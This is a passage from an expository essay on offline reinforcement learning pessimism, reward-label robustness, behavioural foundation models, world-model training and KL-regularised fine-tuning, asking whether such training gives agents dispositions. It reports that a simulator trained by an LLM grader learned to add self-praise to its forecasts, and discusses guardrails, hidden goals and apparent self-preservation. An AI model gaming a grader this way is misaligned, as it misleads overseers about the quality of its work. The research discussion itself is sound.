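The maximum tends to pick overestimated moves when the data have gaps. Suppose that in every recording the household robot turns right at the hall table, which is worth 0.7. The network also estimates values for five unrecorded moves. If each is really worth 0.5, and the estimates are off by anything up to 0.4 in either direction, then about three times in four at least one estimate will exceed 0.7, and the robot will choose that move. A robot that practises would try the move and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't, and the formula passes the error back to earlier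 states.

Offline algorithms deal with this through pessimism. Some penalise actions that are rare in the data, some rule them out, some keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and some assume the worst case consistent with the data. In effect, they all maximise a deliberately low estimate of the return.

### Training on the wrong reward

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested how much reward labels matter by replacing them. They kept the recorded states and actions but set every reward to zero, to a random number between 0 and 1, or to the negative of its true value. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. Two, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. IQL and CQL are popular with practitioners, and the decision transformer predicts actions from a desired return and has no built-in pessimism.

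Fifteen of the datasets come from D4RL, a standard benchmark, and record three simulated bodies under policies of varying quality. One body is the one-legged hopper. Its true reward gives a point for every step it stays upright, more for moving forward and slightly less for effort. Scores run from about 0 for random movement to about 100 for an expert. These are some of the results for ATAC:

| Recordings | Average in the data | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
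|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, random policy | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

In the first row, agents trained on each of the three wrong rewards did better than agents trained on the true one. The negated reward penalizes the hopper for staying up and for moving forward, yet agents trained on it stayed up for an average of 998 out of 1,000 steps and hopped forward nearly as well as an expert. Agents trained on the true reward lasted 808 steps, and the policy that produced the recordings lasted 457.

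Two details of the set-up helped the agents trained on wrong rewards. First, Li and colleagues removed the moments when the hopper falls from these agents' training data. On the random-policy recordings, this seems to explain much of the gain, because ATAC's score with the true reward also rose, from 5.6 to 18.8, when they removed the falls. On the mediocre recordings, it rose only from 84.8 to 88.1. Second, they tried up to four settings of each algorithm, most of which changed how pessimistic it was, and kept whichever scored best on the true task, so the true reward had some influence even on agents that never trained on it.

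The effect also clearly fails in some cases. HalfCheetah can't fall in a way that ends the episode, so all its recordings are equally long, and training with wrong rewards did no better than cloning in most cases. On the mixed recordings it did much worse. CQL failed almost completely on most of the data for the two-legged walker. On the mediocre recordings, its score dropped from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with zero reward. The decision transformer mostly gave the same results whatever the reward labels, but this is weak evidence about pessimism because it doesn't explicitly maximise return.

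### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues show how the effect arises in a small grid world, where an agent has 20 steps to reach a key, worth +1, while avoiding lava, worth −1. Every other move is worth −0.01. They recorded 500 episodes: 100 in which the agent took the best path to the key and stayed there, and 400 in which it walked into the lava, where the recording stopped. Behaviour cloning copied the majority and walked into the lava. PEVI, a simple pessimistic algorithm, reached the key with all four kinds of reward label and earned the best possible return, 0.92.

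PEVI gives a very low value to any situation that doesn't appear in the data, including whatever would come after a recording stops. Suppose this value is −3 and the short episodes reach the lava on the fourth move. The two paths then compare as follows, with each random label counted at its average of 0.5:

| Labels | Lava path, if nothing follows the cut | Lava path, with −3 after the cut | Key path |
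|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1.03 | −4.03 | 0.92 |
| Zero | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Random | 2 | −1 | 10 |
| Negated | 1.03 | −1.97 | −0.92 |

Without pessimism, the agent has no reason to prefer either path under zero reward, and it prefers the lava path under the negated reward. With pessimism, it chooses the key path in every case, but this depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty were −1 instead of −3, the lava path would be worth about 0 under the negated reward, and the agent would choose it.

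More generally, Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem that nobody wrote into it:

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c} = 0,$$

where $V^\pi_f$ is the expected discounted sum of $f$ under the policy $\pi$, $\tilde r$ is the reward on the labels, right or wrong, and $c(s,a)$ is 1 if the pair never occurs in the data and 0 otherwise. The agent has to stay within the data support for the whole episode, and the labels only decide among the policies that do so. The researchers call this a survival instinct. It differs from copying, because each step towards the lava is a perfectly familiar one. A pessimistic agent avoids those steps because the recording stops soon afterwards.

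Bias in the data also contributes. When recordings stop at failures, the long ones are mostly successes, so an agent that tries to stay within the data ends up succeeding. In the hopper recordings of mediocre performance, the score is almost proportional to the length of the episode, so any policy that stays upright as long as possible also travels far. Experts' recordings are biased differently, because an agent can stay within them only by doing what the expert did.

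The bias sometimes depends on a small choice, such as where to mark the end of an episode. Li and colleagues also trained agents on 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, where every episode originally lasts 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds. They ended each episode at success and marked it as final, so that a finished task counts as lasting forever. On the peg-insertion task, ATAC then succeeded 92% of the time with negated rewards, compared with 82% with true rewards and 58% for behaviour cloning. They say that data without the markers would generally not have this bias.

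### Right data or right reward

Their main theorem bounds how far the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ on the true reward $r$:

$$V^{\pi^*}_r - V^{\hat\pi}_r \le \epsilon + O(\iota).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest shortfall among policies that solve the constrained problem for some reward in a chosen class of possible labels. The term $\iota$ shrinks as the algorithm becomes more pessimistic and the dataset grows. The shortfall $\epsilon$ is small regardless of the labels if every policy that stays within the data is nearly optimal. It is also small if the labels rank those policies correctly, whatever else the data contain. Li and colleagues call this double robustness, because either a good reward or a good data bias is enough.

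The theorem holds only if the data cover everything the best policy does, the rewards are bounded, and the algorithm is pessimistic enough. The proof also doesn't account for how hard it may be to find a policy that stays within the data. A second part of the theorem guarantees that an agent trained on data with only safe states will rarely leave them. To test this, the team deleted the unsafe steps from 16 datasets and trained on the rest with the true reward. ATAC kept within the safety limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialised safety algorithm on each task. That is good by current standards but well short of a guarantee.

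Li and colleagues also warn that a bias can conflict with what the user wants, and that the right reward would then not produce the right behaviour. This is consistent with double robustness, because the theorem's first condition is that the data cover the best policy. If everyone in the robot's recordings took the short route past the vases, the best policy lies outside the data and the theorem does not apply. A sufficiently pessimistic robot will then take the short route however heavily the labels penalise breakage.

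Good behaviour that is merely rare in the data can also be hard to produce with a correct reward. PEVI subtracts $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ from the estimated value of an action with $n$ recordings. With $\beta = 1$, 400 recordings of the short route and 4 of the long one, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.50 if the algorithm applies them once per route. This difference of 0.45 adds to the short route's existing advantage of 0.15, so a designer who wants the long route has to deduct more than 0.60 for breakage. Social biases in records of human decisions pose the same problem, and the team points out that designers can't easily correct them by relabelling the data with a different reward.

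### Broader recordings give the reward more to decide

If the reward matters so little because the data are narrow, it should matter more when the data offer several ways to stay within them. The hopper results support this. PSPI agents trained with the negated reward scored 89.4 on the mediocre policy's recordings but only 31.0 on recordings from many policies, where agents trained with the true reward scored 101.4. There, agents with either reward stayed up for the full 1,000 steps, so those with the negated reward presumably learned to stay up while barely moving forward. With these recordings, the data kept the hopper from falling whichever reward was used, but its speed depended on the reward labels.

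Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had independently found that replacing all rewards with zeros or a constant often worked as well as using the true rewards, or better. They said the reward is needed when the data are highly variable or come from several tasks. Later researchers have mostly used wrong rewards to check their datasets. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used the same three wrong rewards to confirm that the choice of reward made a difference on its datasets. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared true with zero reward for IQL. On most of its tasks, the other scores fell between these two, so the labels did matter there. It adds that offline algorithms largely ignore the reward on purely expert data.

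Designers face a trade-off, because broad data let a good reward achieve more but also let a bad one do more harm. Li and colleagues therefore question the common advice to collect the most varied data possible, at least for designers who don't trust their reward.

### Turning a reward into a prompt

So far, the labels were there during training. Behavioural foundation models such as BFM-Zero get their reward only afterwards, as a prompt. Many of them use forward-backward representations, which separate where a policy goes from how much anyone values being there. They approximate the discounted future visits to each state $s'$ as

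$$M^{\pi_z}(s' \mid s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s'),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of states in training, $F$ summarises where the policy $\pi_z$ will go after action $a$, and $B$ summarises each possible destination. Both are lists of $d$ numbers. Once somebody provides a reward, the model averages it over sampled states to get a prompt, and the action values follow:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[B(s)\,r(s)\right], \qquad Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r.$$

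To prompt the model with a pose, one uses $B$ of that pose, and for a movement the average of $B$ along it.

Suppose the household robot's lists have only two entries, one for reaching the door and one for stepping on a vase. If the short route breaks the vase on the third step, its $F$ is $(0.81, 0.90)$, while the long route's is $(0.66, 0)$. A reward for the door alone gives the prompt $(1, 0)$, so the short route scores higher, at 0.81 to 0.66. If the owner adds a penalty of 0.2 for breakage, the prompt becomes $(1, -0.2)$, the short route's score drops to 0.63, and the robot takes the long route without retraining. However, no prompt could have made the robot careful if pretraining had produced no entry that separates broken vases from whole ones, so even this robot is not as neutral as it looks.

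Forward-backward training can in principle learn the best policy for any reward if its representation is large enough and its data cover every state, but real models meet neither condition. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) reports that when coverage is poor, these models tend to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks people care about. This failure may depend partly on the method, since *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports good policies from low-coverage data on which other methods fail.

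### What human motion data add

Tirinzoni and colleagues' answer, FB-CPR, is to let a simulated humanoid practise while it learns to resemble people. They used 8,902 motion-capture clips, about 29 hours of walking, dancing, greeting and housework. A discriminator $D(s,z)$ estimates how likely it is that a state comes from the clips and not from the policy, and the humanoid receives the extra reward

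$$\log \frac{D(s,z)}{1 - D(s,z)},$$

which is 2.2 if the discriminator is 90% sure that the state is human and −2.2 if it is 90% sure that it isn't. This pull towards the data is softer than pessimism, because the humanoid can leave the recorded movements if the task reward outweighs the loss. The clips also influence which tasks it practises, since some of the practice prompts come directly from them.

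The team compared FB-CPR with TD3, a standard algorithm retrained from scratch for each task. Across 45 rewards, such as for jumping or moving forward, FB-CPR achieved 61% of TD3's score. But 50 people who watched clips of both judged that the two completed these tasks about equally often. They found FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. When the task was to reach a pose, those figures were 69% and 6%, though TD3 succeeded more often. The rewards left much about the movement unspecified, and the motion data supplied those details.

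Moving like a human explains only part of FB-CPR's lower score. FB-CPR used one model for every task, while TD3 had a new policy for each. Part of the gap also came from the network, since a larger FB-CPR network with a modified design reached 72%. The judgements of naturalness likewise compare two whole systems, though it's hard to see what besides the recorded data could explain so large a difference.

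The clips also affect which movements the model learns well. FB-CPR struggles with movements on the ground, which are unlike most of its data. BFM-Zero applies the method to a real humanoid robot. Li, Luo and colleagues trained the model on 40 recordings of several minutes each, then tested it in simulation on movements and poses from another collection. It followed the new movements about as accurately as the old ones, but its average error in reaching poses rose from 1.10 to 1.47. The team cautions about such comparisons, since the new poses may be harder.

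On the real robot, pretraining also determined behaviour that no prompt mentioned. When somebody shoved the robot while it was prompted only to hold a T-pose, it drew in its arms, took several quick running steps, slowed down and spread its arms again. Li, Luo and colleagues attribute similarly natural recoveries in other tests mostly to the training method, the reward for human-likeness and the safety penalties.

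### A value or a limit?

Whether these tendencies are dispositions depends on whether the agent could do otherwise. The hopper that kept moving forward under a negated reward probably could not, because the mediocre recordings contained few ways to stay up without advancing. With more varied recordings, the same reward labels led to much less forward movement, so the hopper's progress reflected a limit on what the original data could teach it.

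Staying upright is different, since any policy can fall over. But "survival instinct" is a misleading name for this tendency, because pessimism favours familiar data. Li, Misra and colleagues deleted the falls because an agent could otherwise have stayed within the data by falling. The hopper avoids falling because nothing familiar follows, whereas the curiosity-driven Atari agents in Burda and colleagues' experiments avoided dying because death led somewhere too familiar. In both cases, the apparent self-preservation depends on how the designers handled the end of an episode.

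Pessimism is also applied during training. The finished policy maps states to actions and needn't contain any estimate of what the recordings covered. If somebody pushes the agent into a state that isn't in the data, the theory doesn't predict that the agent will try to return. A value should persist across varied situations, and the experiments offer little evidence on this point. The Meta-World agents were tested on goals that weren't in their recordings, but those tests measured task success.

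The humanoids' human-like style is a better candidate for a disposition, because it persists across dozens of prompts. Some of their other failings are plainly limits on ability rather than dispositions. For example, FB-CPR's humanoid senses only its own body, so it can be neither careful nor careless with a vase. *P-BFM* (2026) lets a prompted humanoid respond to terrain by adding perception of it, and *I-BFM* (2026) lets one respond to objects by including them in the states that a reward can refer to.

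It is less clear whether the humanoids could move in a less human way if a task called for it. The same simulated body can when trained with TD3, but that produces a different network. An experiment with BFM-Zero suggests a way to find out. Standing on one leg with a 4-kilogram load on its torso, the robot lost its balance within 5 seconds. Li, Luo and colleagues then searched for a better prompt, without changing the network's weights, and the robot stood for more than 15 seconds. The network already had the ability, but the first prompt had not elicited it. A similar search could look for prompts that make the robot move efficiently but unlike a person. Finding some would mean the humanlike style is a disposition, while finding none after a thorough search would make it look more like a limit.

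Even then, it wouldn't be a value, because it doesn't favour any outcome. The prompt specifies the outcome, and the recordings give the humanoids a preferred way to reach it.

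## Can a model trained to predict the world acquire preferences?

A world model's forecasts don't favour any action by themselves, since something else has to rank the outcomes. But engineers build world models mostly to improve agents. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model's value by the quality of the decisions it lets an agent make. An agent that depends on a world model in this way can acquire tendencies in several ways.

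### Simulator, planner, starting weights

Engineers can use the world model as a simulator for training a separate agent. They can also keep it running after that training, so that a planner can use it to predict the results of several actions and pick the best. Or they can turn the world model itself into the agent, so that one network learns first to predict and then to act.

An agent trained in a simulator learns whatever behaviour is rewarded there. If simulated vases never break, a robot learns to walk straight past them, and it will do the same in a real house. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy can keep biases from imagined experience even when it no longer uses the world model.

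The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained a language model to simulate software environments, including a search engine, and then trained a second model to look things up inside the simulation. They instructed the simulator to return search snippets that hinted at the answer without giving it. The agent went from opening 2.5 full pages per attempt to opening 4.0. An agent trained with a live search engine, where snippets often contained enough, went down to 1.5. The habit of opening more pages was useful, since the agent from the simulator also scored higher on a benchmark of real web searches (50.3% against 45.6%), although every fact it had trained on was fictional. Task rewards taught both agents their habits, but the design of the simulator determined which habit was rewarded.

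A bias in the model's forecasts matters for as long as a planner uses them. Planners make the bias worse because they tend to pick actions whose results the model overrates, much as offline algorithms without pessimism do. But an agent that is free to ignore the forecasts often does. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine vision-language models simulate an action before taking it. In the games and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were right. Most models outside the GPT-5 family still did worse on average with the simulator than without it. Some used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and models often misread or misapplied its forecasts.

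When the world model's own weights become the policy, there is no interface between the two where someone could check what the policy inherits. In that case, what the network can learn depends on which parts of the data the training loss covers.

### Which words carry the loss

Take a log of sessions in which software agents managed people's files. In 90% of cases the agent asked the owner before deleting anything, and in the rest it just deleted. A model that trains to predict the agents' actions minimises

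$$L_{\text{act}} = -0.9 \log \pi(\text{ask} \mid s) - 0.1 \log \pi(\text{delete} \mid s).$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.33, when $\pi(\text{ask} \mid s) = 0.9$, while a model that gives both actions even odds has a loss of 0.69. Once someone lets the trained model act, it therefore tends to choose actions in the same ratio as in the log, so this training is the same as behaviour cloning.

Now suppose the loss covers only what the agents saw next:

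$$L_{\text{obs}} = -\sum_t \log p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t}, a_{\le t}).$$

The action $a$ is only an input to the prediction. Given that an agent deleted a folder, the model predicts an empty directory, and given that the agent asked, it predicts the owner's answer. The loss does not include the model's own probability of asking, and the ideal forecasts would be the same if the agents had asked only 10% of the time. The ratio does affect accuracy, because the model sees nine times as many examples of what follows a question as of what follows a deletion.

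Still, a language model uses the same weights to generate observations and actions. An update that improves its predictions of observations will usually also change the probabilities of its actions, by an amount the loss doesn't control. Observations can also include people's reactions. If owners thank agents that ask and complain about those that don't, the model learns to predict these reactions, and so learns something about what people like. Later training may or may not use this knowledge.

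In practice, a few lines of code determine which tokens count toward the training loss. *ECHO* (2026) trains an agent on both its own actions and the terminal's output. A task reward adjusts the actions, a prediction loss applies to the output, and two masks separate the two signals within a single pass through the network.

The Qwen team trained a model to predict observations, starting from more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and Android phones. In the first of three stages, the model predicted the environment's responses, with the recorded actions as context. The team removed most of the loss on responses that merely echoed the action, since these contain little information about the world. In the second stage, the model learned from 7,094 examples to reason in writing before each prediction. The third stage was reinforcement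 learning, with a pool of about 92,000 examples.

None of the three stages rewarded the model for copying the choices in the logs. The model could still have picked up tendencies elsewhere. A general-purpose model wrote the reasoning for the second stage, and the loss included that reasoning. The network had also had ordinary language-model training before the first stage.

The third stage is the most interesting here because it was no longer pure prediction. Another language model graded most of the forecasts, and the simulator learned to add self-praise to them, such as saying that an operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The team countered this by basing a tenth of the reward on exact, rule-based checks and by narrowing what the grader could give credit for. The self-praise arose because forecasts were rewarded for their effect on the grader. A prediction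 loss on a fixed log would never have favoured it, since adding words that aren't in the log increases the loss.

### Does learning to predict change how an agent acts?

World-model training made Qwen's models better simulators. On the team's benchmark of 2,170 forecasts, the larger model rose from 54.7 to 58.7 out of 100, slightly above GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The training also made a smaller model a better agent, even though the team gave it only the reinforcement-learning stage, in which it predicted single observations and used no tools. It improved on all seven agent benchmarks, including three with kinds of task that were missing from the training. The gains ranged from 3.4 points (fixing software bugs) to 12.8 points (collecting facts from the web). The predictions it wrote down while working came true 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. The team concluded that the model had learned to simulate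 before acting.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, came to a similar view with a simpler method. They took the situations in a set of expert demonstrations, had the agent try alternatives to the expert's action, and recorded what happened. The agent first trained to predict those results,

$$L_{\text{IWM}} = -\sum \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a),$$

and then, with the same weights $\theta$, to imitate the expert. In terms of the file log, it first learns what happens when an agent deletes without asking, and only afterwards learns to ask. Any 90% tendency would enter at the second step.

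This beat imitation alone on all eight benchmarks with each of three models. On a simulated online shop, the smallest model's success rate rose from 41.8% to 60.2%. In unfamiliar versions of a text-based household game, the 8-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 63.3% to 78.1%. The advantage sometimes shrank after later reinforcement learning with a task reward, but it never reversed. The higher success rate is evidence of a lasting capability rather than a lasting preference.

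Neither project checked whether the agents improved because their predictions were *correct*. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, did. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to predict what would happen next in the same household game. One copy earned reward for matching the true observation. Another earned it for matching a real observation from some unrelated moment, and a third got its reward by coin flip. With a list of permitted actions in the prompt, the agents then performed as follows:

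| Training | Correct forecasts | Success per attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts | Steps spent going in circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 24.7% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 3.3% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 2.1% |
| Random reward | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 1.9% |

Training on the wrong consequences ruined the forecasts but lowered the success rate by less than three points. Even training on coin flips nearly tripled the success rate, probably partly because the untrained model failed to produce a workable action on 63% of its steps, compared with 14% to 20% after any of the three kinds of training. When the prompt didn't list the permitted actions, the copy trained on true observations did worst of the three.

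Che and colleagues also compared choices directly, at 710 fixed points in the game. The copy with true targets favoured the true next observation over a false one by 9.19 nats more than the copy with mismatched targets did, a factor of nearly 10,000 in the odds. Although the two copies had learned very different things about the world, they chose similar actions after reasoning.

This result comes from one small model in the household game after brief fine-tuning, so it can't settle what happens when prediction makes up most of an agent's training. Che and colleagues themselves cite a controlled experiment with Rubik's cubes in which better internal models predicted larger gains from later training. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) suggests one way to reconcile the results, arguing that accurate prediction and good decisions are different goals. It gets better agents by training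 them only on what they say they need to know. Either way, the audit makes it harder to identify values by comparing an agent's behaviour before and after training. If random rewards can change that behaviour this much, a new tendency after world-model training may have nothing to do with the world model.

### Forecasts that lean towards success

A world model can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 configurations of video models that show what a robot will do next. The models received either successful actions altered so that they should fail, for example by weakening the robot's grip or making it let go too early, or written descriptions of such failures. The test measured how often the video showed the failure. Nine of the 12 configurations showed it less than half the time, and scores ranged from 12.8% to 87.2%.

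Yang and colleagues call this optimism bias and suspect the training data, since people who record robots mostly keep the attempts that worked. They describe the forecast as a product of two factors,

$$p(v \mid o, a) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(v \mid o)\; p_{\text{residual}}(v \mid o, a),$$

where $v$ is the predicted video, $o$ the opening scene and $a$ the action. Say the scene alone suggests success at odds of 9 to 1, because nearly every recording that starts like this ends well. If the model has learned that a weak grip counts against success by only a factor of 4, the odds are still 9 to 4, and it shows success 69% of the time.

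One comparison supports the suspicion about data. After further training on recordings of one robot succeeding, the 2-billion-parameter version of a model called DreamDojo completed 92% of ordinary tasks in its videos, up from 14%, but its score for showing failures fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. The earlier score may have been higher partly because that version rarely produced a recognisable success of any sort. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 12.8% for showing failures both before and after the further training, so the added recordings of successes can't be the only cause of low scores.

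A false belief is enough to explain why such a model seems to "want" the robot to succeed. Suppose the household robot plans with an optimistic world model, and its designer deducts 0.3 for a broken vase. The short route is worth $0.81 - 0.3p$, where $p$ is the chance of breakage, and the long one is worth 0.66. If the true chance is 0.8, the short route is worth 0.57 and the robot should take the long one. But if the model predicts 0.2, the short route appears to be worth 0.75, and the robot takes it even though it still deducts 0.3 for a broken vase.

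In principle, we can tell a mistaken belief from indifference to vases by correcting the forecast and seeing whether the choice changes. This robot would switch to the long route as soon as $p$ went above 0.5, while a robot that didn't care about vases would keep taking the short one. The test stops working if a policy is trained inside the optimistic model and then runs without it, because there is no longer a forecast to correct and the mistaken belief has become a habit of taking the short route.

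### When a predictor chooses what it sees

So far, the predictors have had to forecast whatever was in front of them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets out a theory from neuroscience, called active inference, in which the predictor also decides what to observe next. It has a goal distribution $g$, which gives high probability to the observations it is meant to bring about, and it chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy:

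$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \Big( \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log \tfrac{1}{g(o_t)}\big] - I_\pi(s_t; o_t) \Big).$$

The first term measures how surprising the agent's expected observations $o_t$ would be if the goal were a prediction. Levine's example is a creature that "predicts" a body temperature of 37°C and puts on a coat to make the prediction come true. Minimising this term alone is ordinary utility maximisation, with $\log g$ as the utility. The second term is the expected information from the observations about the world's hidden state, $s_t$.

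An ordinary utility maximiser values information only if it might lead to a better decision, whereas the active predictor values it directly. Suppose the robot passes a closed cupboard that is equally likely to be full or empty, and the contents have no bearing on its task. Looking inside would yield $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats of information. If the detour adds 0.5 to the first term, $\mathcal{F}$ still falls by 0.19, so the active predictor makes the detour, which the utility maximiser would skip.

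An agent that actually computed this formula at every step would look into cupboards in any house, and this tendency is closer to a value than the habits a curiosity reward may leave in a policy. However, the preference comes from the rule for choosing actions, which somebody had to write down. Getting better at prediction doesn't select that rule, and other rules give other preferences. If the agent tried only to minimise its expected surprise, with no goal and no bonus for information, it would head for the most predictable place it could find, a dark and quiet room.

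Current language agents fall somewhere in between. *ECHO*'s agent trains on the results of its own commands, so its actions determine what it sees. But its prediction loss only corrects its forecasts of those results and does not reward actions for having predictable results. If an engineer added prediction error to the reward, the agent would be trained to seek results that are hard to predict, or easy to predict if the error counted as a penalty.

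Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, build a safety argument on this separation. They propose a predictor whose training depends only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, not on what happens after people use its answers, so nothing in training directly favours predictors that steer events. A guardrail would also block any answer the predictor forecasts to be harmful. To cause harm despite the guardrail, the predictor would have to underestimate harm across many questions in a coordinated way. They argue that very few networks would do this by accident, and prove that under their assumptions training is unlikely to produce one.

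By this standard, neither Qwen's simulator nor ordinary language models qualify. The simulator's final training stage depended on a judge's reaction to its forecasts. As for language models, Bengio and colleagues think that imitating human text plausibly passes on human drives, and they propose relabelling most text as claims that somebody made. They specify what the relabelling must achieve but don't give a finished method.

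MiraBench casts the most doubt on one step in Bengio and colleagues' argument, the rarity of coordinated errors. If a harmful plan needs 20 separate underestimates, and each happens independently one time in ten, the odds against it are $10^{20}$ to 1. If all 20 share a cause, such as a dataset without failures, the chance may be nearer to one in ten. Without any goal, DreamDojo came to predict good outcomes for almost everything. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this problem. It is relative to what the data support, and they say that whether the data reveal the relevant dangers is a separate matter. If their argument holds, hidden goals are unlikely in a predictor of this kind, but it could still approve a dangerous plan by mistake.

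### The missing measurement

No published experiment seems to have measured an agent's values, or its safety-related dispositions, before and after world-model training. Che and colleagues came closest by counting some of their agents' behaviours. After training, the agents went in circles less often. They also proposed an action and then decided against it on 11.7% of sampled steps, up from 6.0% before training. The rate was 11.7% whether they were trained on true observations or with random rewards. These tendencies concern how an agent works and don't favour any particular outcome.

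The file log example could be turned into a direct test. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the observations from a log in which agents asked before deleting 90% of the time, and another on a log in which they asked 10% of the time, with the actions masked out of the loss in both. They could train two more copies on the same logs with the outcomes shuffled. All four would then manage files in new settings where asking takes a little time. If the first copy asked more often than the second, the rate of asking in the logs would have affected behaviour through the shared weights. If the copies trained on true outcomes asked more often than those trained on shuffled ones, learning the consequences of deletion would itself have made the agents more careful.

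## Why might fine-tuning leave a pretrained disposition in place?

Suppose pretraining gave the household robot a strong tendency to take the long route, and an engineer fine-tunes it on a reward that favours the short one. Whether fine-tuning overcomes this tendency depends on how heavily the training objective penalises departures from the pretrained behaviour, how clearly the reward distinguishes the two routes, and whether the robot ever tries the short one.

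### The cost of leaving the base policy

Treat each route as a single action $a$. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty then maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base policy. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ is zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1:

$$r(a) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0.$$

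Since $\lambda$ is the same for every action, this rearranges to

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)}{\beta}\right).$$

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that this is the only maximum, and that every action the base policy can take keeps a nonzero probability. The formula also implies that an action with zero probability under the base policy stays at zero, however high its reward.

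The odds between two actions are therefore the base odds multiplied by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. Suppose the worse of two actions is 99 times as likely as the better one under the base policy, and the better one earns 1 more unit of reward. At $\beta = 0.5$ the multiplier is $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and the better action's probability rises to only 6.9%. At $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, and the probability rises to 99.6%. The two actions are equally likely at $\beta = 1/\ln 99 \approx 0.22$.

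The short route earns the robot only 0.15 more, so $\beta$ has to fall to about 0.033 before the two routes are equally likely. A habit spread over many steps is harder to change. If taking the short route means departing from the base policy's usual action at each of five steps, with a 1% chance each time, the base odds against it are about ten billion to one and $\beta$ has to fall to 0.0065.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this kind of training as Bayesian inference, in which the base model supplies the prior. It adds that a model trained on web text is a convenient starting point rather than a principled one.

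Engineers set the penalty weight $\beta$ mainly to protect the model's abilities and the variety of its outputs, and the right setting differs between tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested values from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small language model. On one task, the strongest penalty kept solutions about as varied as the initial policy's (0.93 against 0.91 on the paper's scale), and the model still solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On another task, the same penalty limited success within eight attempts to 20.7%, while a method that replays earlier solutions reached 81.6%.

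The reference policy can also change during training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that the penalty for distance from a fixed reference eventually stalls training. ProRL, a training method, therefore periodically resets the reference to a recent version of the policy. If each round of training reached its optimum, the multiplier would apply again after every reset. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of the better action in the 99-to-1 example would be 6.9% after the first round, 36% after the second and 80% after the third. A penalty that looks strong in any one round may therefore do little to preserve a disposition over many rounds.

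### When two actions earn the same reward

If the rewards are equal, the multiplier is $e^0 = 1$ and the odds stay at 99 to 1, whatever the value of $\beta$ and however often the reference policy is updated. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) identifies equal rewards as one of the common settings in which the objective itself favours a narrow range of outputs. Weakening the penalty makes it easier to abandon bad actions, but it doesn't improve the odds of a rare good action against a common one with the same reward.

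Suppose a model chooses among three actions with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, and only the first two earn a reward, of 1 each. Fine-tuning with a weak KL penalty nearly eliminates the third and leaves the others at about 83% and 17%. Their ratio is still 5 to 1, though the gap in percentage points has grown. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls this a reinforcement bias, because each correct answer gains probability in proportion to what it already had.

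It might seem that removing the penalty would free the agent from its base odds, but it can make them more lopsided. A softmax policy stores a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. Plain policy-gradient training changes each score in proportion to

$$p_a\,(r_a - \bar r),$$

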